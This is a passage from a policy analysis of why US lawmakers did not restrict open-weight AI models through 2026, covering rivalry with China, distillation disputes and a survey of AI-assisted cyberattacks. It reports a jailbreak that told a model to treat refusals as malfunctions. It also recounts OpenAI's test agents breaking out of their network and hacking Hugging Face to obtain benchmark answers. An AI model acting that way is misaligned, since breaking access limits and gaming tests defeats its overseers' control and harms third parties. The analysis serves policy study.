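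Suppose Alder finishes a model on 1 March 2027 that is as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models of that day. A ban stops Alder from publishing the weights but still lets it sell access. If open models continue to trail closed ones by six to seven months at cyberattacks, a foreign developer will publish an equal model in September or at the start of October, and the ban on Alder's model will no longer protect anyone.

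The delay could still be valuable. Suppose the power companies use Alder's hosted model to find the weak points in their systems, and need nine months to fix them. Attackers would have had nine months to exploit them if Alder had published in March, but have only two or three with the ban. If the repairs take three years, the ban only shortens the dangerous period from 36 months to 29 or 30, a reduction of less than a fifth. The ban therefore helps much more where defenders can act quickly, as with software updates, than where they have to replace equipment.

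The example favors the ban by assuming that Alder is at the frontier. If Alder were half a year behind, an equal foreign model might already be available, in which case the ban would delay nothing. This was roughly the situation in October 2026. The top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the leading American developers kept their strongest models closed by choice. A ban would mainly have guarded against one of them deciding to release its weights. Meta, for example, planned in August 2026 to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, even though an earlier, closed version had got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems.

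The example undervalues the ban in another way, because a permanent rule would apply to each new generation of models, so anyone relying on open weights would always be some months behind. The lag might grow if foreign developers could no longer learn from published American models, though they could still try to distill the hosted ones.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Users who have a model's weights can remove today's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. If developers could build safeguards that stayed in place whatever a user did to the weights, they could publish a dangerous model without giving users its dangerous abilities.

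The most encouraging results so far come from filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but this probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write it.

Safeguards can also fail by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary fine-tuning by users with no bad intentions weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. A developer's own test results may therefore be a poor guide to the versions people actually use.

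A safeguard in published weights also has to withstand every technique that anyone invents later. MacCarthy points out that users can strip safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation, but a company that hosts a model has a chance to notice.

A law could accept imperfect safeguards and permit publication if removing them cost more than most attackers can afford. Alder's model would fail this test because its safeguards can be removed for a few hundred dollars. If removal cost $30 million, the safeguards would stop nearly all criminals, though not a hostile government. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure the cost of removal.

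### How officials treated the problem

One proposal, SB 1047, did have its shutdown duty narrowed because weights cannot be recalled once released. No wording could have made the original duty workable for a model that people had already downloaded.

Blumenthal, Hawley and the consultants at Gladstone AI, who wanted restrictions, drew the opposite conclusion. They saw the permanence of a release as the main reason to act before it happened. Officials who opposed restrictions mostly gave other reasons. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) summarized his position as favoring exports of such models over a ban. A year after his remarks, the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models, which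 MacCarthy attributes partly to the industry's campaign.

Unenforceability is therefore a good explanation for why no one seriously tried to outlaw weights already in circulation. It is a poor explanation for the lack of a rule on new American models, because the government could have enforced one against a few companies. A legislator could still have seen little point in such a rule if Chinese developers were going to publish similar models a few months later.

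## The explanation from competition with China

Chinese competition can also make American open-weight models seem necessary to the country. Many businesses and universities want a model they can run and adapt on their own machines. If the law stopped American companies from publishing one, some of these users would switch to a hosted American model, but others would download a Chinese one and build on it. Chinese companies would gain customers and more influence over technical standards. People who give this explanation argue that once politicians saw open weights as a contest between countries, a structured-access mandate looked like surrender, and hardly anyone in Washington wanted to propose one.

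The strength of the argument depends on what users would download instead. Suppose the law stops the hypothetical company Alder from publishing its model, and a manufacturer in Indonesia refuses to send its designs to an American server. The United States loses almost nothing if the next-best downloadable model is also American, but if it is Chinese, a Chinese company gains the user that Alder lost. The explanation should therefore be weak for 2023, when the best-known open-weight model was Meta's LLaMA, and stronger for later years, as Chinese models improved.

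### How officials came to favor open weights

Before 2025, members of Congress who linked AI models to China mostly worried that China would get American models. Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs* describes the ENFORCE Act of May 2024 as a way to limit exports of AI models to foreign adversaries. Its sponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House select committee on China. Mark Zuckerberg was already making the opposite argument in July 2024, when he wrote that closing American models to keep them from China would not work and would only disadvantage the United States and its allies.

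On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that could compete with the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The release unsettled US markets (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). A week later President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

The first legal responses aimed to keep DeepSeek out of government. By 11 February Texas, New York and Virginia had barred it from state devices, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced similar bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In June a bipartisan group in Congress proposed to block Chinese AI from federal agencies. Associated Press' *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reports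 that Moolenaar opened a hearing on the subject by saying the country was in "a new Cold War".

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, went further and treated American open weights as an asset. It said that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value", and it called for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values". The plan left release decisions to developers but told the government to create a supportive environment for open models, for example by giving researchers more access to computing and helping small businesses adopt the models. It also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

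A year earlier, NTIA had also favored openness but had described evidence that would justify restrictions. The Action Plan's passage on open models describes no such evidence.

Chinese models kept improving. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. According to Telecom Live's *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, an advisory body to Congress warned that cheap Chinese models now dominated worldwide usage rankings and had a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage". American companies also used Chinese models. By April 2026, O'Brien notes, the maker of the coding tool Cursor had acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model.

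### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot released its next major model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. It also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models and cost about 40% less.

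K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at cyberattacks. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

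The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

So K3 was close to the frontier in work that customers pay for but well behind it in hacking, which worries security officials. At that time, a rule against publishing the American models most capable of hacking would still have denied attackers abilities that no downloadable Chinese model had.

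In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

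The day after K3's release, White House adviser David Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with regulation, citing bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, which could work as a structured-access mandate by license. Sacks was therefore using a Chinese open-weight model to argue against licensing, one of the four routes to a mandate.

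A weakness in his argument is that Chinese developers do need government approval before they offer a model to the public, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* points out. The Cyberspace Administration of China must be satisfied that the model meets its strict content rules. These checks cover a model's output and are different from a test for dangerous abilities, but they show that a country can require approval and still produce competitive models.

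### The accusation of distillation

Within days of the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and other officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that did this covertly and on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

Sacks had made such an accusation in 2025, when he said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI made similar allegations in February 2026, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers the same month. In April, Kratsios described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns based mainly in China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish those responsible.

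Moonshot denied that it had distilled K3 from other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's. There is stronger evidence that Chinese developers distill American models in general. The House committees report that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. This makes the charge against Moonshot believable, but it does not show that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable 5 in particular.

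The dispute let the administration oppose Moonshot without opposing open weights. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" and criticized only covert, large-scale copying.

The allegation that Moonshot copied Fable also weakens the case for structured access as a way to keep American technology from China. Fable is a closed model, so if Moonshot did copy it, it did so through the hosted service, and a ban on publishing American weights would not have prevented this. The remedy is tighter control of hosted models, which companies can introduce themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing their conversation history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

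### Earlier attempts to restrict Chinese models

K3 revived a private argument among officials about Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four earlier attempts inside the administration to discourage or block their use, most of them in 2025.

| Proposal | Where it came from | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designations | Commerce Department | Put several Chinese AI developers on the export blacklist |
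| Security advisory | National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office | Warn American companies about the developers, without a legal ban |
| Executive order on hosting | White House | Let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Use powers over foreign technology against Chinese open-source models |

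Axios' sources say that officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all four measures. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who has since left, was a key voice on that side. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) gives a different explanation for the Entity List proposal. It reports that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Both accounts may be true, and neither describes anyone stopping the measures to protect American open-weight developers.

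The blacklist might not have achieved much anyway. It mainly limits what a company can buy from the United States, although Axios says a listing would effectively cut off American access. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf offered Zhipu's models even though Zhipu was already on the list.

### From talk of a ban to the measures of late 2026

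By July 2026 several opponents of restrictions had left the administration, and officials had suggested many measures. Just Security's first article lists emergency economic powers, a ban in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure rules, and informal pressure, such as summoning companies before hostile congressional committees. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who predicted that officials would avoid a formal ban and create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Most of the industry signed the open letter against restrictions that month.

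The measures that followed were narrow. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems*, 2026). The news came days after DeepSeek had released a new model (Chen, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, 2026), but that model cannot have prompted the order, because the signed text is dated 24 July.

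China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also objected to new sanctions, unrelated to K3, over stolen trade secrets. Those sanctions targeted five companies linked to a former Google engineer, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

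The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the Commerce Department introduced a rule in November that tightened Chinese developers' access to computing. The limits also cover some advanced computing outside China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, expected that month, might be delayed until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's major releases might grow from six months to a year or more. If these delays happen, they will weaken the case against an American mandate, because a rule on American weights has fewer drawbacks when Chinese developers take longer to publish an equivalent.

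The administration was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped a disclosure rule would discourage companies from using the models without angering the industry or Beijing. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that week and struck a warm tone. In early December, a private American company could still legally download K3 and build a product on it.

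### The House bill to promote American open-weight models

Congress, meanwhile, was working on a bill to help American open-weight developers. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, passed a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 1 September 2026. Its sponsor is Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from using American open models and to develop policies that help those models compete at home and abroad. The department would also have to publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and any help the models give with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only models from American developers would qualify for support, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source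 AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

The weapons assessment shows how competition with China has shaped the bill. Fine-tuning can remove an American model's safeguards too, so the question of whether published weights help someone make a weapon applies equally to both countries' models, but Evans' office lists it only among the risks of foreign models.

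*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (Global Times, 2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, called the bill a sign of deep anxiety in Washington. The bill was still far from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

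Others wanted to go further. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues for a safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, so this proposal is nearly the opposite of using liability to mandate structured access.

On 20 November Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products. Chinese models were the three most used on the marketplace OpenRouter in October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The two chairmen compared Chinese AI to the telecom equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American carriers. The House intelligence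 committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

The OpenRouter figures also count against part of the surrender argument. No American law stopped anyone from publishing weights, yet Chinese models took the lead, largely because the strongest American developers chose to keep their best models closed.

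### How the same rivalry supports restrictions

An American company that publishes a model's weights makes them available to the Chinese military and Chinese competitors. That fear was behind ENFORCE, and it is most convincing when the model is far ahead of anything Chinese developers have. The case for publishing is strongest when Chinese models are about as good, because users can easily switch to them and secrecy protects little. The two arguments are partly compatible, since a rule could restrict only the few American models with a large lead in dangerous abilities. Tests of K3 in July 2026 suggested that such models existed.

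Rivalry with China also leads people to call for restrictions on Chinese models in America. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that a DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's test requests about hacking and fraud, while similar American models refused almost all. The security company CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. Running a model on American hardware keeps data out of China but does not fix either problem.

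The finding about hidden flaws is a good reason to be careful with Chinese models in particular. The finding about refusals matters less, because users can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes an immediate ban, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies. It recommends regular public testing, then standards, and only then restrictions under the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology. Commerce used those powers in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to keep Chinese technology out of connected cars.

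*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that Chinese models should face the same tests as American ones, and that treating only the Chinese models as dangerous is protectionism. It proposes sending complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission, which can already keep infringing products out of the country. Under its plan, any model that failed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control would be barred from the US market, so Alder would have to pass too. A law that Congress passed because of Moonshot could therefore become a structured-access mandate for American companies, if the testers considered how easily users can remove safeguards.

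### Whether the timing fits

All the proposals from 2023 and 2024 had stalled before R1 was released, and the last of them, ENFORCE, had expired 17 days earlier. Zuckerberg's essay shows that some people were already citing rivalry with China as a reason to oppose restrictions, but in Congress fear of China had mostly increased support for them and had helped ENFORCE win its committee vote easily.

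The period after R1 is harder to interpret because DeepSeek published the model on the day Trump took office. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI that same day, before Washington had reacted to DeepSeek. The new administration would probably not have restricted open weights even without R1, though it might have promoted them less eagerly.

Moolenaar's record is better evidence, since he led the select committee both before and after R1. In 2024 he sponsored ENFORCE, a bill that could have required a license to publish weights, and in 2026 he asked for public computing for companies that publish them. This was only a partial reversal, because McCaul had said that ENFORCE would not restrict open models, and Moolenaar wanted to weaken China's position both times. But by 2026 he evidently thought that American open weights helped do that.

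Competition with China did not stop the government from restricting some closed American models in 2026, or members of Congress from proposing that officials approve frontier models before release. Officials and legislators were more lenient toward open-weight models. The voluntary White House framework of August 2026 apparently left them out, and the House bill written specifically about them would promote them. Competition probably did prevent one kind of proposal after 2025, a ban aimed specifically at American open-weight models, because its supporters would have had to explain why customers should download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 instead.

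## The explanation from the absence of a catastrophe

A big enough disaster might have outweighed the fear of helping China. By 6 December 2026, nobody had traced a mass-casualty event to an open-weight model. People who give this explanation argue that legislatures rarely restrict a profitable technology because of a forecast, but act quickly once it has visibly killed or injured people. On this view, better experiments or weaker lobbying would have made little difference without victims.

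### How disasters lead to laws

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explains why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. He describes three things that develop more or less separately: problems that people want fixed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A law becomes likely when someone brings them together during a short "policy window". A disaster can open a window by making a problem hard to ignore, but Kingdon found that it seldom does so alone and has more effect if it confirms an existing worry.

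Thomas Birkland studied such disasters in *After Disaster* (1997) and called them focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or suggest that worse is coming, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of them at about the same time. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained debate in Congress than hurricanes, partly because scientists and engineers had organized to promote earthquake policy.

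American drug law is the usual example. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked the taste and smell but not the toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. A bill to replace the old drug law had been stalled in Congress since 1933. It became law in June 1938, with an added clause that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

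The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market. When newspapers told her story in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years on a bill that was largely about drug prices. Congress passed the bill within three months, without its main price provisions. It required companies to prove that new drugs worked, which would not have stopped thalidomide, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. The birth defects had created support for a bill that Kefauver had started for other reasons.

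Both times, Congress already had a bill. Supporters of structured access were less prepared, because almost nobody in Congress had written a rule on publishing weights. If a disaster had happened in the summer of 2024, the closest thing to a finished text would have been the Center for AI Policy's model bill. The absence of a catastrophe therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though a catastrophe would probably have led more people to draft rules.

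### Documented misuse up to December 2026

The best-attributed cases involve closed models, because the developer can consult its own records. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Two months earlier, Lee (2025) reported that a suspected North Korean group had used ChatGPT to forge a South Korean military ID. Some criminals disguise the closed model they use. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes Xantharox, a dark web toolkit that its sellers advertised as custom-made although it ran on public models such as Gemini.

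The clearest example of attackers using downloaded models is Kimsuky, the North Korean group that researchers suspected of forging the military ID. According to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026), the security firm Genians found that the group had built three systems for running models offline, so no provider saw its requests. This is good evidence that Kimsuky worked with open models, but weaker evidence of how much damage the models added.

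Cases involving DeepSeek are harder to classify because the company both publishes weights and sells access to hosted models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a lone hacker who used DeepSeek as an autonomous attacker and directed it through Telegram. The campaign did not fully compromise any target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

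*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a later attack that went further. An agent running on DeepSeek Flash spent more than two weeks attacking a telecom company and 13 organizations that used its data center and cloud. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. It also reported reaching millions of patient records, though it is unclear whether Malbear Labs, the firm that discovered the campaign, checked this claim with any victim.

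The attacker in that campaign, which Malbear called Operation Snowball, got past the model's refusals by telling it, in a prompt of about 78,000 characters, to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Someone who controls the weights can train the refusals away, but the long prompt suggests that the attacker had not done so. Similar prompts sometimes work on hosted models, so it is uncertain whether publishing the weights made any difference to this attack.

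Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI, according to OODA Loop's summary of findings by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. TeamT5 thinks the groups mainly use open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3, but it could not always identify the model. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT. The attacks might have increased for reasons unrelated to AI.

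In the autumn of 2026 attacks became much more common. Many of the attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI models plan and carry out stages of a break-in. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had dealt with such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Firms that help hacking victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) links the frameworks to breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT.

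The attacks were also fast. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers planted hidden access programs on three servers at an internet provider in 13 minutes. Microsoft connected the intrusion to one framework, CyberStrikeAI. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker collected passwords, keys and other secrets from victims including Harvard University and SoftBank. The security firm CloudSEK named the campaign React2Keys.

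A framework's name doesn't reveal which model it used. Xantharox combined HexStrike, one of the frameworks on CISA's list, with Gemini. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google found a system that used both frontier models and models running on the attackers' own machines. The system compared software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked anyone who had not installed it. Google called it "exploit_agent" and could say little about its operators beyond the Russian comments in its code.

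| Case | Model | Reported effect | How investigators identified the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code attacks (November 2025) | Closed | About 30 organizations targeted, a few breached | Developer's records |
| Lone hacker (May 2026) | DeepSeek, hosted or downloaded | No target fully compromised | Records of the attacker's sessions |
| Kimsuky (August 2026) | Open models run offline | Unclear | Traces of the group's own systems |
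| Operation Snowball (November 2026) | DeepSeek Flash, hosted or downloaded | Telecom company breached, 13 other organizations attacked | Files the attacker left exposed |
| exploit_agent (November 2026) | Frontier and locally run models | French websites targeted | Attackers' code |
| React2Keys (December 2026) | Six AI tools and services | More than 50,000 secrets stolen from over 400 organizations | Attacker's infrastructure |

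These reports describe stolen data and disrupted services, not deaths. The open-weight models they name are usually Chinese. If one of these attacks had killed people, Congress might well have banned Chinese models and left American developers free to publish their own.

Another way to judge open weights is by what happened after a dangerous model came out. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's new open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testers at CAISI also rated the model highly capable at cyberattacks.

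Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favors open models, wrote a few weeks later that little had visibly changed in the month since the weights came out. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had leaked in April. "Black October", a burst of serious software flaws and reported hacks, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit it.

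The timing of Black October fits the idea that GLM-5.3 helped attackers. However, closed models were improving and free attack frameworks were spreading during the same months, so the timing can't show how much of the increase came from open weights.

### Why misuse of downloaded models is harder to detect

When someone misuses Gemini, Google can find the account and disable it. With a downloaded model, investigators usually depend on the attacker's mistakes, and a more careful attacker leaves less to find. Malbear found Operation Snowball during a routine search for unprotected directories, and CloudSEK learned about React2Keys by getting into some of the attacker's infrastructure.

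Investigators can seldom tell from malicious code which model helped write it. In May 2026 Google concluded that a criminal group had probably used AI to write an exploit, because the code had textbook-style comments and an invented severity score. But Google could not identify the model and said only that it did not think Gemini was involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026).

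Suppose attackers carry out ten serious attacks with hosted models and ten with downloaded ones. Investigators have a 50% chance of identifying the model in each hosted case, but only 5% in each downloaded case. The chance that they identify the model in none of the ten cases is about 0.1% for hosted models and about 60% for downloaded ones. Finding no misuse would therefore be strong evidence that hosted models were safe, but weak evidence about downloaded ones.

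It is reasonable to conclude that open weights have not been used in an attack that killed thousands of people, because nobody would overlook such an attack and investigators would put far more work into tracing it than into tracing lesser misuse. The same reasoning does not show that lesser misuse of open weights is rare.

Poor attribution also makes a focusing event less likely to lead to a mandate. If criminals used a downloaded copy of the hypothetical company Alder's model to black out a region for a week, investigators might recover only the malicious program and never learn which model the criminals had used. Congress would then probably hold hearings on power grid security. In 1937, by contrast, doctors could connect the deaths to a labeled bottle, and FDA inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made.

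CISA's guidance on the autumn attacks fits this pattern. The agency treated the attacks mainly as a network security problem. It said the frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale without changing their basic methods, and it told organizations to strengthen their defenses. Advising defenders is CISA's job, so the guidance is weak evidence of what Congress will do.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

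The AI incident with the quickest effect on Congress began as a laboratory test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to find the upper limit of the models' abilities.

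The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an intermediary server. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server's software and moved across OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might have the answers to the benchmark, and broke into its production database to get them.

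Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the target's perspective. The agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on a data-processing machine, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company detected the intrusion partly with AI and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

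The security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the agents had done. It first tried commercial models from frontier developers, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the job in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys inside the company. Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

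Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published its account on 16 July, but supporters of openness were already drawing lessons. David Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese ones would do (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that defenders needed the same capabilities as attackers and that open source was the fastest way to provide them. After OpenAI came forward, Nvidia launched an alliance of companies that called open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", Axios reported.

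Some legislators were more worried about losing control of AI. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bipartisan "kill switch" bill that cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

The incident was a poor argument for structured access. OpenAI had not published the weights of the models involved, and no outside user had misused the models, so a ban on publication would not have prevented it. Licensing was the only one of the four routes to a mandate that could have helped, and only if the license covered development and internal testing.

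Supporters of a mandate could still learn from the incident, because OpenAI had weakened the usual protections, leaving its models roughly as unprotected as anyone can make a downloaded model. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterward because it controlled the weights. Frank Teruel, an executive at the security company Arkose Labs, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that copies people have already downloaded will never have the filters that protect hosted models. His warning is reasonable for future open-weight models, but in July 2026 an open-weight model had just helped the victim.

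### Safety laws passed without a disaster

Legislators sometimes act before anyone is visibly hurt. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate these gases in 1977, and federal agencies banned most of their uses in spray cans the following year. Scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985. Manufacturers had cheap substitutes, which made it easier to act early.

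Genetic engineering fits the explanation better. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and two years later the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the research it funded. Members of Congress then introduced bills to extend the rules to private companies. No accident happened, many scientists came to think the risk was smaller than they had feared, and none of the bills passed.

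In AI, several measures have advanced without a catastrophe. California and New York passed transparency laws for frontier developers, which burden companies much less than a ban on publishing weights would. The ENFORCE Act easily won its committee vote. Forlini notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's closed models after reports that users could get around one model's safeguards. *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan push for AI regulation in September.

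SB 1047 is the hardest case for this explanation. California's legislature passed it by large majorities even though no catastrophe had occurred and the bill would have exposed developers to heavy penalties. Governor Newsom rejected waiting for a catastrophe in his veto message, but he might still have signed the bill after one, because a veto would have been much harder to defend.

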